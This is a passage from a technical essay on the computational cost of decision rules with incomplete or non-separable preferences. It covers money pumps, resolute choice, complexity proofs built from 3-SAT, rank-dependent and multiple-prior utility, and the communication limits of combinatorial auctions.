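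Reasoning backward can still take a lot of computation, because the agent has to predict its later choices and incomplete preferences leave many of those open. Petersen therefore uses a "splitting" procedure proposed by Wlodek Rabinowicz. Wherever several options are acceptable, the agent splits the problem into one version for each option, solves them all and picks its favourite solution. Two acceptable options at each of ten points can produce 1,024 versions. If every choice in the five-stage problem were open in this way, the agent would again have to consider all two billion plans.

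A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* worries that small decision trees leave out most of the trades a real agent could make. Petersen replies that his results make no assumptions about the tree's size or complexity. This answers a worry about whether the rule works, but it doesn't show that a limited agent could apply it to a large tree.

Petersen's results for agents that can see only part of the tree seem more useful here. Suppose the agent gives up A because it thinks moving on leads straight to B, and then discovers that it could also take A−. Under a broader version of the rule, the agent must never take something when it knew it could have had something better, so it has to take B even though it doesn't prefer B to A−. Petersen shows that such forced choices can't fill every gap in the agent's preferences, however many choices it faces. He suspects the same holds when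 the tree includes chance events, but these results don't cover that case.

### Objections to looking back

Gustafsson rejected rules of this kind before Thornley proposed his. He argues that when the agent chooses between A− and B, A is no longer available, so the fact that it could once have had A is a sunk cost. On his view, only the agent's preference between the remaining options should guide it, and it has no preference between them. He thinks the mistake was giving up A, because a rational agent doesn't give up an option when that might leave it worse off and can't leave it better off.

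But Gustafsson shows that this precaution isn't enough to protect the agent. Let A−− be the egg minus two dollars and B− the album minus one. The agent receives up to four offers:

| Offer | If it accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | It gets offer 2 |
| 2 | A−− | It gets offer 3 |
| 3 | B | It gets offer 4 |
| 4 | B− | It keeps A |

At offer 4, the cautious agent might take either option. At offer 3, refusing could therefore leave it with B− instead of B and couldn't leave it with anything it prefers to B, so it would accept. Offer 2 is then effectively a choice between A−− and B, and the agent might take either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave it with A−−, which is worse than A−, and couldn't leave it with anything it prefers to A−. So it accepts A−, although it could have kept A by refusing every offer.

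Gustafsson takes this as evidence that incomplete preferences are irrational, but an agent that follows Thornley's rule avoids the loss. It can't take A−− after refusing A−, or B− after refusing B. If it refuses the first offer, it knows it will end up with A or B, and it likes neither less than A−.

So the rule works here, but whether a rational agent may follow it is disputed. Handfield, in *Decisions, History and Incommensurate Value*, accepts the comparison with the sunk cost fallacy but defends such strategies because they avoid many money pumps and probably help in dealings with others. Thornley can also point out that his claim is about what advanced artificial agents will do, not what rationality requires. If the question is whether an agent has enough computing power to follow the rule, the charge of irrationality doesn't matter much, since a designer could build the rule in.

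Uncertainty creates a further problem. Theorists often represent incomplete preferences with several utility functions, and say that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when every function gives the first a higher expected utility. Suppose there are two functions, and option P scores 10 on one and 0 on the other, Q scores 0 and 10, and R scores 4 on both. The agent has no preference between R and P, or between R and Q. But a fair coin flip between P and Q has an expected utility of 5 on both functions, so the agent prefers the flip to R.

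If the agent refuses the coin flip, Thornley's rule forbids it from choosing R later, even though it does not prefer either of the flip's possible prizes to R. The agent has to remember the flip as a whole, because it could not detect the problem from a list of the prizes. Comparing two lotteries also requires calculating two expected utilities for each utility function.

Some people will find a preference for the flip absurd. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) defends the principle that an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. The paper proves that, if an agent's preferences are incomplete over a wide enough range of options, this principle conflicts with independence, the usual form of separability across chance events. The result isn't aimed at Thornley or Petersen,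 but it limits how much computation their agents could save when handling uncertainty, because one that accepts the principle has to give up independence and can then no longer rely on dynamic programming.

### Improving one plan at a time

John Pollock, in *Thinking about Acting* (2006), begins from the observation that the value of an act depends on what else the agent is going to do. Agents therefore have to evaluate plans. But they can't look for optimal ones, because there are far too many. His alternative, "locally global planning", gives the agent one master plan containing everything it currently intends to do. The agent looks for small changes and makes those that improve the whole:

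gain from a change = value of the master plan with the change − value of the master plan without it

Pollock measures value by expected utility, but the method works for any agent that can assign a value to a whole plan. It also protects against some money pumps. If the professor's master plan is to pay the dean's fee, she only has to compare it with "refuse all three offers" to see that she should change it.

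Whether an agent finds a better plan depends on which changes it considers. If the professor considers only a different answer to the first offer, and expects to accept the second, she compares A minus the fee with B and keeps her bad plan. Similarly, suppose a pair of shoes is worth $10, a single shoe is worth nothing, and each shoe costs $1. If the agent has no shoes, adding either shoe alone makes the master plan $1 worse. An agent that considers one purchase at a time therefore buys nothing, although buying both would gain it $8.

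Considering larger changes helps, at a price. With thirty items to choose from, there are 30 ways to add one, 435 ways to add two and 4,060 ways to add three. That makes 4,525 candidates instead of a billion, but the agent will still miss a combination that pays off only when it has four items. (Planners can also take larger steps by settling the main parts of a plan before the details, which computer scientists call hierarchical planning.)

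Michael Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack, in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), use an agent's existing intentions to reduce the number of options it has to evaluate. Someone who intends to catch a three o'clock train rules out a three o'clock film because the two conflict, without working out what the film would be worth. Their design also includes an override that lets the agent consider a sufficiently important problem or opportunity even if it conflicts with existing intentions. This partly answers Binmore's worry that agents who stick to their plans will rely on choices they made with little thought.

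The work a filter saves depends on which intentions the agent has. A complete plan for the six-stage problem contains 63 choices. Fixing the choices at the first two stages settles only three of them and cuts the number of possible plans by a factor of eight. Fixing those at the last two stages settles 48 and leaves only 32,768 plans. An intention such as "go home at six whatever happens" can save much more work than a decision about what to do next, because it covers many situations at once.

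The filter tests whether an option fits the rest of the plan. It doesn't treat parts separately, since whether the film passes depends on the train. But it doesn't evaluate whole plans either, because it can reject an option even when a different plan built around that option would be much better.

Pollock's method evaluates whole plans if the agent calculates the gain from a change by comparing two complete master plans. It saves effort by comparing few plans, and it doesn't require a plan's value to be the sum of the values of its parts. But a master plan can be very large, and recalculating its value for every possible change would take a long time. A busy agent might assume that a change doesn't affect the value of the rest of the plan unless it notices a reason to think otherwise. This default would fit well with Pollock's wider work on reasoning from assumptions that new information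 can overturn.

With that default, the agent follows the package principle wherever it hasn't noticed an interaction. The bettor that treats its second sale as independent of its first will make both sales and can still lose 10 cents whichever horse wins.

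## How hard it is to find the best plan when preferences are not separable

An agent that improves one plan at a time cannot tell how far its plan falls short of the best one. To be sure of finding the best plan, it has to solve the whole decision tree. How long that takes depends on the rule it uses to score plans. Since 2008, a group of computer scientists, mostly in Paris, has worked this out for several rules that violate expected utility theory. The agents they study are resolute, meaning that they score complete plans at the outset and then follow the one with the best score.

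This section measures running time against the size of the tree, which is the number of points where the agent chooses, a chance event occurs or the problem ends. Backward induction visits each point once, so an expected-utility maximiser needs time proportional to the size of the tree, however many plans the tree contains.

Backward induction fails for people with Allais's preferences, as in the earlier lottery with a hundred tickets. Gilbert and Spanjaard use a small decision tree with the same pattern. With probability 0.75 the agent gets nothing. Otherwise it chooses between $3,000 for certain and a gamble that pays $4,000 with probability 0.8. Most people prefer the $3,000 when that is the only choice they face. But from the start of the tree, the two plans offer a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, and most people prefer the second.

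Several rules reproduce both preferences, but some of them need far more computation than others.

### Rank-dependent utility and branch and bound

The economist John Quiggin proposed rank-dependent utility in 1982 to accommodate choices like these. The agent lists a plan's possible payoffs from the worst, x₁, to the best, and computes

value = u(x₁) + Σ φ(chance of getting at least xᵢ) × [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)]

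where the sum runs over every payoff above the worst. Each step up in utility counts according to the chance of getting at least that far, after the function φ has adjusted that chance. If φ leaves chances as they are, the formula gives expected utility.

Suppose that utility equals dollars and φ(p) = (p + p²)/2, which counts every chance strictly between 0 and 1 at less than its face value. The small tree then gives these values:

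| Option | Valued at the later choice | Valued at the outset |
|---|---|---|
| Take the $3,000 | 3,000 | φ(0.25) × 3,000 = 468.75 |
| Gamble | φ(0.8) × 4,000 = 2,880 | φ(0.2) × 4,000 = 480 |

Backward induction selects the $3,000, which gives a plan worth 468.75, although a plan worth 480 is available. It fails because φ applies to the total probability of reaching a payoff anywhere in the tree, so how much a branch adds to the plan's value depends on what the agent does in other branches.

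Gildas Jeantet and Olivier Spanjaard proved in 2008 that finding the best plan in a decision tree under this rule is NP-hard. *Décision séquentielle dans l'incertain* (Jeantet, 2008) outlines the branch-and-bound search they wrote for this problem. The search fixes the plan one choice at a time. For each partly fixed plan, it computes an upper limit on the value of any completion and uses that limit to decide what to discard.

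Jeantet computes the limit by dynamic programming, even though dynamic programming can't find the best plan under this rule. For each payoff, the agent can work backward to find its best chance of getting at least that much. This is an ordinary expected-utility problem, with a utility of 1 for reaching the payoff and 0 for missing it. Together, these best chances define an imaginary lottery that is at least as good as every real plan at every payoff level.

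In the small tree, the best chance of at least $3,000 is 25%, and the best chance of $4,000 is 20%. No single plan achieves both, but a lottery that did would be worth φ(0.25) × 3,000 + φ(0.2) × 1,000 = 588.75, so no plan can be worth more than that. Once the agent has found that gambling is worth 480, it discards the plans that take the $3,000, because they can be worth at most 468.75. This saves nothing here because only one such plan exists, but in a large tree the same comparison may discard billions of plans.

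Jeantet tested the search on the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* In the Spanish version, the contestant answers up to 15 questions worth €150 to €300,000. She may stop before any question and keep what she has won, and she can use each of three lifelines once. A simple model of the game has 14,400 decision points, and the program solved it in under a second.

A more detailed model, in which the questions depend on one another, has 75 million. On a computing cluster with 64 gigabytes of memory, the program found the best plan in about 50 minutes (2,992 seconds) with a convex φ, which discounts chances as in the example above, and in about 67 minutes (4,026 seconds) with a concave φ, which inflates them.

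The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single game. With only 15 prizes, the imaginary lottery has few payoff levels to track, which probably helped. A tree whose endings all had different values would have many more levels, and the limits might also be too loose to discard much.

Still, this program is a difficult case for step 3 of the argument from cost, the step from reusing stored values to valuing parts separately. The program constantly stores and reuses values, yet the agent it serves keeps its non-separable preferences throughout.

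### Weighted expected utility

Another rule that fits Allais's choosers turns out to need little more computation than expected utility. Weighted expected utility, which the economist Soo Hong Chew developed, assigns each outcome x two numbers, a utility u(x) and a positive weight w(x), and scores a plan by a ratio:

value = (probability-weighted average of u) ÷ (probability-weighted average of w)

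Gilbert and Spanjaard rescale the payoffs so that $4,000 becomes 1 and $3,000 becomes 3/4, and use u(x) = x² and w(x) = 1 − √x + x². At the later choice, the $3,000 has a value of 0.808 and the gamble 0.8. At the outset, the plan to take the $3,000 has a value of 0.152 and the plan to gamble 0.2. Backward induction fails here too, because the value is a ratio of two averages, and the ratio does not add up across branches even though each average does.

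A plan is worth more than some number λ exactly when its average of u(x) − λw(x) is above zero. For any fixed λ, that average is an expected utility, which the agent can maximise by backward induction. Gilbert and Spanjaard use this fact to adapt a method that Werner Dinkelbach published in 1967. The agent starts with any plan, sets λ to that plan's value, and uses backward induction to find the plan with the highest average of u(x) − λw(x). It then repeats the process with the new plan, stopping when the value no longer rises.

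In the small tree, suppose the agent starts with the plan to take the $3,000, which gives λ = 0.152. The $3,000 then scores 0.457 and the gamble 0.648, so the agent switches to the gamble. The agent works through the tree again with λ = 0.2, the value of the new plan, still prefers the gamble, and stops. If the later choice were the whole problem, λ would end up at about 0.81 and the agent would take the $3,000.

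So little computation is enough because the rest of the tree affects the later choice only through λ, the value of the whole plan. Step 2 of the argument from cost is correct that the agent can't work out the value of each part once and keep it, but the agent only has to repeat the work a few times.

On random trees with 349,525 choice points, the method took 0.91 seconds on average and went through the tree fewer than four times. A second method, adapted from Nimrod Megiddo, took 3.6 seconds, but its running time is guaranteed to grow no faster than the square of the tree's size. Gilbert and Spanjaard also solved a detailed model of the quiz show, which they estimated had about 80 million nodes, in 73 seconds with the first method and 104 with the second. They used a computer with a 2.4 GHz Intel Core i5 processor and 8 gigabytes of memory. To their knowledge, no one had previously found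 a polynomial-time method for a rule that accommodates the choices people make in Allais's example.

Some other rules don't even need the repetition. Backward induction requires only a property called monotonicity: if one lottery is at least as good as another, putting it in the other's place inside a larger lottery never makes the larger one worse. Fargier, Ben Amor and Guezguez (2012), in *On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees*, examine agents that grade events by how possible they are instead of assigning probabilities. One cautious rule scores an option by

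value = max over payoff levels u of min(u, degree of certainty of getting at least u)

One rule gives an option a score of 0.5 if the agent is certain to degree 0.7 of getting a utility of at least 0.5, and to degree 0.3 of getting at least 0.9. The rule satisfies a weak form of monotonicity, so backward induction finds a best plan in polynomial time. Finding a best plan becomes NP-hard if the agent instead multiplies each step up in utility by the degree of certainty of reaching it, then adds the results. This sum has the same form as rank-dependent utility.

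Monotonicity is a weak kind of separability across chance events, so the cautious rule fits the claim that easy computation goes with separable preferences. It doesn't fit the further claim that easy computation leads to expected utility. Weighted expected utility is a counterexample to both claims.

### Circular preferences and randomised plans

Preferences that run in a circle cause a different difficulty, because no scoring rule can represent them. Gilbert and Spanjaard illustrate this with three dice that the mathematics writer Martin Gardner described:

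- A has the faces 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4.
- B has the faces 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6.
- C has the faces 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5.

Suppose two players each roll a different one of three dice, A, B and C, and the higher number wins. A beats B with probability 25/36, B beats C with probability 21/36, and C beats A with probability 21/36. An agent that always prefers the die more likely to win therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

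Peter Fishburn's skew-symmetric bilinear utility can represent such preferences. It replaces the utility of an outcome with a number s(x, y) for how strongly the agent prefers outcome x to outcome y, with s(y, x) = −s(x, y). For two plans p and q, the strength of preference is the average over all pairs of outcomes:

s(p, q) = Σ p(x) q(y) s(x, y)

Expected utility is the special case in which s(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), and weighted expected utility is the one in which s(x, y) = u(x)w(y) − u(y)w(x). For the dice, s is 1 if x is higher than y and −1 if x is lower, so the agent prefers A to B with strength 14/36, B to C with strength 6/36, and C to A with strength 6/36.

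For every die the agent might choose, it prefers some other die, so Gilbert and Spanjaard have it pick the option whose largest losing margin is smallest. A and C tie with a largest losing margin of 6/36 each, while B loses to A by 14/36. Backward induction doesn't help, because how good a plan looks depends on which other plan the agent compares it with.

Finding the best plan under this rule is NP-hard if the agent must settle on one definite act at every choice. The proof turns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that is itself NP-hard, into a decision tree. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false or x₅ is true", and the question is whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied.

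In the tree, chance picks a variable and the agent declares it true or false. The agent then gets a prize that corresponds to one of the clauses the declaration satisfies, or to none. The agent can also refuse to play and take one of several rival prizes. Each clause has a rival that the agent prefers to a plan exactly when the plan has no chance of reaching that clause's prize. So a plan beats all its rivals only if its declarations satisfy every clause, and whether "x₁ is true" is a good declaration depends on what the agent declares about the other variables. A second version of the proof makes the preferences over the prizes transitive, so the hardness doesn't come from cyclic preferences among sure outcomes.

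If the agent may randomise, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. In the dice example, if the agent picks A with probability 3/13, B with probability 3/13 and C with probability 7/13, it prefers no single die to this mixture. In the tree built from a puzzle, the agent can declare a variable true some of the time and false the rest, and so reach the clauses on both sides. It then only has to find the right proportions, which it can do by linear programming.

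*Decision Analysis under States-Additive SSB Preferences* (1987) had already used linear programming for a special case of Fishburn's theory, but the decision first had to be rewritten as a table. A table listing every plan would be far too large even for the six-stage problem. Gilbert and Spanjaard avoid the table by giving each point in the tree two variables, one for the chance that the plan reaches it and one for the best result a competing plan could give from there.

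Their program took an average of 2.8 seconds to solve trees the size of the five-stage problem and 73.7 seconds for the six-stage size. This is slower than for the other rules because the program has to include a term for every pair of endings, and the number of pairs rises from about a million at five stages to nearly 17 million at six.

*Oracle-based Algorithms for Optimizing Sophisticated Decision Criteria in Sequential, Robust and Fair Decision Problems* (Gilbert, 2017) also treats the problem as a game the agent plays against itself. Once the rival plan is fixed, s gives every outcome an ordinary utility, so the agent can use backward induction to find the plan it most prefers to that rival. The agent adds this plan to a list, finds the mixture of listed plans that none of them beats, and looks for a new plan that beats the mixture. With the dice, an agent that starts with A finds C,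 then B, and then the mixture above. *Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions* (Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues) uses the same approach for Markov decision processes, in which different histories can lead to the same state.

Randomising can also improve the plan itself. Jeantet gives an example with rank-dependent utility in which φ(p) is 0 at p = 0, 0.45 for positive p up to 0.7, and 1 for p above 0.7. One option pays 10 or 1 with equal probability and is worth 1 + 0.45 × 9 = 5.05. The other pays 5 for certain and is worth 5. If the agent takes the first with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.6, it gets at least 5 with probability 0.8 and gets 10 with probability 0.2. The mixture is worth 1 + 4 + 0.45 × 5 = 7.25, more than either option. An expected-utility maximiser never gains this way, because it values a mixture at the weighted average of its options'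 values.

*Computing rank dependent utility in graphical models for sequential decision problems* formulates the search for a plan as an integer program when the agent has rank-dependent utility and seeks risk. Integer programs are hard to solve in general, but this one reduces to a linear program if the agent may randomise.

An agent that randomises has to carry out the option it draws, even if it would then prefer another. Jeantet's agent, after drawing the option that pays 5, would prefer the one worth 5.05, and an agent that draws A from the mixture of Gardner's dice would prefer C. Gilbert suspects that decision makers may not accept randomised plans at all. That seems likely for people, but a designer who builds an agent that can keep to a plan may have less reason to object.

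### A hard problem with only one plan to value

In the cases so far, each plan is easy to value, and finding the best one is hard only because there are so many. Under some rules, valuing even a single plan is hard.

Daniel Ellsberg's well-known urn contains one-third red balls, and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities explains both preferences. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed that such people consider every probability distribution consistent with what they know and judge an option by the worst:

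value = min over distributions P of the expected utility under P

The chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, so a $1 bet on black has a worst-case value of 0, while the same bet on red is worth 1/3.

Fargier, Jeantet and Spanjaard, in *Resolute Choice in Sequential Decision Problems with Multiple Priors*, add a coin toss before the draw. If the coin lands heads, the agent bets on red or black. If it lands tails, the agent bets on red or yellow. A correct bet on red pays 1 − ε, where ε is positive but less than 1, and a correct bet on black or yellow pays 1. There are four plans:

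| Bet after heads | Bet after tails | Worst-case expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | (1 − ε)/3 |
| Red | Yellow | (1 − ε)/6 |
| Black | Red | (1 − ε)/6 |
| Black | Yellow | 1/3 |

When each choice is considered alone, red guarantees some chance of winning and the other colour guarantees none, so backward induction bets on red both times. But betting on black after heads and yellow after tails wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains, because that probability is half the chance of drawing black plus half the chance of drawing yellow. Backward induction does not account for this because it evaluates the bet after heads as if the urn had no black balls and the bet after tails as if it had no yellow balls, though no urn in the problem lacks both.

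Coordinating such assumptions across a large tree is what makes valuing a plan hard. Fargier and colleagues prove this with another construction from 3-SAT, this time without any choices:

1. Chance picks one of the puzzle's *m* clauses, each with probability 1/*m*.
2. It then settles whether each of the three variables in that clause is true. A variable xᵢ is true with an unknown probability pᵢ, which may be anything from 0 to 1 but is the same wherever xᵢ appears.
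3. The agent receives 1 if the clause turns out false and 0 if it turns out true.

If an assignment satisfies every clause, setting each pᵢ to 1 or 0 to match it ensures that the agent never receives anything, so the plan's worst-case value is 0. Conversely, if the worst-case value is 0, then every clause has at least one variable that is certain to take a value that satisfies the clause, and these values together solve the 3-SAT problem. A fast method for computing the worst-case value of this one plan would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

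An agent that keeps to a plan, improves it or compares it with a single alternative still faces this difficulty, because it must know what at least one plan is worth. Pollock's agent, for example, would have to solve a problem of this kind twice for every change it considered.

The difficulty disappears if the worst cases at different chance events are independent of one another. Backward induction can then find the best plan by solving a small linear program at each chance event. On a 2.13 GHz Pentium IV with 3 gigabytes of memory, trees of 2,097,151 nodes took 43.2 seconds on average, within a time limit of 100 seconds.

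For trees in which the worst cases are linked, Fargier and colleagues modify backward induction to store sets of plans instead of single values. One plan dominates another if it does at least as well under every possible distribution and better under some. At each point in the tree, their program keeps every plan that no other plan dominates. It combines these plans as it works back, and computes the worst case only for those that remain when it reaches the start of the tree. They gave the program up to 1,000 seconds on the same computer. The table shows average times in seconds for trees of height 10, which have only 2,047 nodes. The columns differ in the width of the range allowed for each probability.

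| Random variables | Range of 0.01 | Range of 0.1 | Range of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | over the limit |
| 7 | 19.1 | 23.0 | over the limit |
| 9 | 87.8 | 142.3 | over the limit |
| 11 | 409.0 | over the limit | over the limit |
| 12 | over the limit | over the limit | over the limit |

With the widest range, trees of height 8 took 37.2 seconds with five variables and 107.6 seconds with six, and exceeded the limit with seven or more. So the program could fail on a tree even though backward induction solved one about a thousand times as large in under a minute when the worst cases were independent.

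Much of the time went into comparing plans, though the number of plans also contributed. A tree of height 10 contains at least two billion plans, but with the narrowest range an average of three were left at the end. To establish that one plan dominates another, the program has to use probabilities for every combination of the variables, and each added variable roughly doubles the number of combinations. One successful comparison took less than a hundredth of a second with 14 variables and 16 seconds with 21.

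### Typical problems and near-optimal plans

NP-hardness concerns worst cases, so these proofs do not show how often hard trees occur or whether a fast method could find a nearly best plan. The trees in the two 3-SAT proofs were built to encode logic problems, whereas the tree for a quiz show was manageable even with 75 million choice points.

Tests by Fargier and colleagues also show that a problem can be slow without containing such a puzzle. To keep the calculations manageable, they did not require a variable to have the same probability wherever it appears, a requirement the 3-SAT construction depends on. Their 2011 program, running on an old processor, still could not handle the random trees. A faster computer would raise the limits in the table, but not by much if each new variable doubles the work.

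An agent that settles for a merely good plan may lose a little or a lot. In the small tree with rank-dependent utility, backward induction finds a plan worth 468.75, about 2% less than the best plan's 480. In the urn game, the loss is tiny when ε is tiny, but backward induction bets on red even when red pays very little. If ε is 0.9, it chooses a plan worth 1/30 when the best is worth 1/3. Comparing all four plans would avoid this loss and take little computation, so the loss comes from choosing part by part, not from NP-hardness.

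In larger trees, an agent may not even be able to approximate a plan's value. In the tree with no choices, the expected payoff is linear in each pᵢ, so some worst case has every pᵢ equal to 0 or 1. The plan's worst-case value is therefore the smallest fraction of clauses that any assignment leaves false. Johan Håstad proved in the late 1990s that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles with a full solution from puzzles in which every assignment leaves almost an eighth of the clauses false. So no fast method can estimate this value to within less than a sixteenth on every tree, unless fast methods exist for all of NP.

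Håstad's theorem doesn't show how hard it is to find a near-optimal plan under rank-dependent utility, where valuing a single plan is easy. But an agent that runs out of time can use branch and bound to calculate the most it could lose by stopping. If it has found a plan worth 480 and no plan can be worth more than 588.75, it loses at most 108.75 by stopping.

An agent can also predict its own later choices and work backward, instead of looking for the plan that seems best at the outset. It can then use many of these rules with about as much computation as expected utility needs, but it risks the losses that sophisticated choosers suffer. In *Sequential Decision Making with Rank Dependent Utility*, Jeantet, Perny and Spanjaard compromise by looking for a plan that scores well at the outset and leaves the agent little reason to abandon it later. *Dynamic decision making without expected utility*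 modifies backward induction for a similar purpose, and the main extra work is linear programming.

All these running times are relative to the size of the tree, so even maximising expected utility becomes impractical when the tree is large enough. A problem with thirty stages, each with two acts and two possible observations, has about 3.8 × 10^17 decision points. At a million comparisons a second, an expected-utility maximiser would take about 12,000 years to work backward through them. No rule is practical for a problem that long unless the agent can avoid treating every history as a separate decision point.

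## How much interaction between the items of a bundle can be valued cheaply

Even without stages or chance events, an agent choosing among thirty items has over a billion bundles to consider. Most preferences fall between the shoe owner's, which need only two counts, and values that follow no pattern, which need a separate number for every bundle. How hard they are to work with depends on whether the agent has to store the values of bundles, state them to someone else, or find the best bundle or the best way to share out the items.

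One of these tasks can be easy when another is hard. An agent that likes every extra item and pays nothing for any of them knows that the best bundle contains every item, even if it doesn't know what most other bundles are worth. In the reverse case, a host wants to invite as many people as possible, but no two who have quarrelled. A list of names and quarrels describes the host's preferences completely, but finding the largest party is NP-hard.

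### Stating values to an auctioneer

Economists have studied all three tasks in combinatorial auctions, which sell many items at once and let participants bid on packages. Governments use them to sell radio spectrum, because a licence for one region may be worth more to a phone company that also holds the licence for a neighbouring region. The usual aim is an efficient allocation, one that gives the bidders the greatest total value.

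Nisan and Segal (2006) proved in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that, if valuations can take any form, a procedure that always finds an efficient allocation of L items between two bidders must sometimes convey at least 2^L − 1 numbers. One bidder would need that many to state a value for every package, so no choice of questions can keep the communication manageable when there are many items.

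The proof pairs each valuation with a second one derived from it. Suppose the first bidder values item a at 3, item b at 4 and both at 10. The second bidder values each bundle at 10 minus the first bidder's value for the remaining items, so item a is worth 6, item b 7 and both 10. All four ways of dividing the items then have a total value of 10.

The first bidder might instead value a at 4 rather than 3. The mirror image of that valuation makes b worth 6 to the second bidder. If the first bidder values a at 4 and the second values b at 7, the only efficient allocation gives a to the first bidder and b to the second, for a total of 11. If those values are 3 and 6, the same allocation totals 9 and every other allocation totals 10. The bidders' messages therefore have to distinguish the first bidder's two possible valuations. The same reasoning applies to any two valuations, so the messages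 must carry as much information as a full list of one bidder's values.

Accepting less than the greatest possible value doesn't necessarily reduce the communication required. With two bidders, selling everything as a single lot always achieves at least half of that value. But to guarantee more than half with 40 items, the bidders may have to send about 138 billion bits, which Nisan and Segal equate to 164 years of continuous typing.

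The theorem applies to an agent that buys for several people and has to ask them what they want. It doesn't show that an agent has trouble valuing bundles for itself, since that agent needn't tell anyone what the bundles are worth.

Once the bids are in, the auctioneer must choose the non-overlapping set of bids with the highest total. This is NP-hard even if each bidder wants only one package and can state its value in a single number. But Nisan and Segal thought communication was the more serious obstacle in practice, because programs could already find optimal allocations with hundreds of items and thousands of bids. Later experience supports them. *Data from Canadian 700MHz and 2500MHz spectrum auctions* (2017) reports that an ordinary computer took a couple of minutes to find the winners and prices in a 2015 auction with 2,239 bids. Simulated auctions with more than 30,000 random bids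 were still feasible to solve.

### Gross substitutes and diminishing returns

Bidders can communicate much less if everyone knows that their values have a certain form. If the value of a package is the sum of the values of its items, thirty numbers describe a bidder's values for thirty items. A wider class, gross substitutes, allows some interaction. A bidder's values belong to this class if raising the price of some items never makes the bidder drop another item whose price hasn't changed. Nisan and Segal show that one price per item is then enough to support an efficient allocation, and that bidders can find such an allocation with communication that grows only polynomially.

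This condition rules out left and right shoes, because a higher price for right shoes makes left shoes less attractive. It also rules out some goods that look like substitutes. Suppose a café owner has four customers waiting and earns $10 for each one she seats. She can rent a table for four at $25 or two tables for two at $10 each. She would make a profit of $20 with the small tables and $15 with the large one, so she chooses the small ones. If the price of one small table rises to $18, her profit from the pair falls to $12. She then rents the large table instead and gives up both small tables, even though the price of one of them hasn't changed.

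The café owner's values show diminishing returns, because having other tables never increases what a table adds to her earnings. Even with diminishing returns, guaranteeing an exactly efficient division of 30 items between two bidders requires communicating at least 155,117,519 numbers, by Nisan and Segal's bound. A simple procedure guarantees half of the greatest possible value with only 60 numbers. The auctioneer offers the items one at a time and gives each to the bidder who gains more by adding it to what he already has.

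### Features that interact in small groups

Another approach allows any kind of interaction but limits how many features interact at once. Under generalised additive independence, the value of an option is a sum of terms, each of which depends on a small group of its features. The groups may overlap. Gonzales, Perny and Queiroz, in *GAI-Networks*, give the example of a diner who wants red wine with meat and white wine with fish, and who prefers cake to ice cream only after fish. Separate scores for the main course, wine and dessert can't represent these preferences, because they would rank meat and fish in the same order whatever the wine. Two small tables can, printed here side by side:

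| | Red wine | White wine | Cake | Ice cream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Fish | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Meat with red wine and ice cream scores 6 + 1 = 7, and the best fish menu scores 4 + 1 = 5. Once the diner picks a main course, she can choose the wine and dessert separately.

With only eight menus, the tables save nothing. But suppose a developer can buy any of thirty plots of land in a row for $7 each. A plot alone is worth nothing, and each pair of neighbouring plots is worth $10 if she owns both. Each of her options has thirty yes-or-no features, one for each plot, and only neighbours interact, so 29 tables of four entries describe her preferences with 116 numbers instead of 2^30.

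To find the best purchase, she starts at the far end of the row. Buying plot 30 gains her $3 if she owns plot 29 and loses her $7 if she doesn't, in which case she leaves it. She stores the best result for each case, $3 and $0, and moves back one plot. If she owns plot 28, buying plot 29 gains her $6, including the stored $3. If she doesn't own plot 28, she leaves plot 29, because buying it would lose her $7 and bring only $3 later. When she reaches plot 1, she finds that owning it leads to later gains of $87. She therefore buys all thirty plots and makes $80, having looked up each of the 116 numbers once.

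She would miss this profit if she used Pollock's method of small changes and considered adding at most three plots at a time, because three plots in a row cost $21 but are worth only $20.

For features arranged this way, Gonzales and colleagues' method takes time proportional to the total size of the tables. The next table shows how their total size grows for thirty yes-or-no features as the groups of neighbours get larger.

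| Neighbours that interact at once | Tables | Numbers in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no interaction) | 30 | 60 |
| 2 | 29 | 116 |
| 3 | 28 | 224 |
| 5 | 26 | 832 |
| 10 | 21 | 21,504 |
| 20 | 11 | 11,534,336 |
| 30 | 1 | 1,073,741,824 |

Each extra feature in a group nearly doubles the total at first, while an extra plot at the end of the developer's row adds only four numbers.

Interactions that form loops cost more, because the method has to merge small groups into larger ones before it can search. Imagine 900 plots in a square, 30 on each side. They have 1,740 pairs of neighbours, so 6,960 numbers describe the developer's preferences. But a search that sweeps across the square has to keep track of which plots she owns along a whole line of thirty, and its tables would need about 1.9 trillion entries. (Methods based on network flows avoid this when neighbours only ever raise one another's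 value, but they don't work in general when some of them clash.)

Constraints can create interactions that the agent's preferences lack. In one of Gonzales and colleagues' tests, options had 15 features with ten possible values each, and the preferences were given by 20 tables that each covered two features. Their program found the best of the million billion options in 4 milliseconds on average. When they added 20 rules that each banned certain combinations of values for two features, it took 1,272 milliseconds.

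The difficulty of finding the best option also depends on how an agent combines its tables. If a group of people add up their utilities, the result is another sum over small sets of features. But the group might instead want the option that leaves nobody too far short of their own favourite. Gonzales and colleagues prove that finding this option is NP-hard, even if each person's tables cover at most three features. They turn each clause of a 3-SAT problem into a person who is happy only if the clause is true, so an option that pleases everyone solves the problem.

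### How few packages bidders name

In practice, bidders state values for very few packages. Many spectrum auctions have used the combinatorial clock auction, which has two phases. In the first phase, the auctioneer announces a price for each licence, and bidders name the packages they want at those prices. The auctioneer raises the prices of licences that too many bidders want, and repeats this until demand no longer exceeds supply. In the second phase, called the supplementary round, each bidder can make sealed bids on as many other packages as the rules allow.

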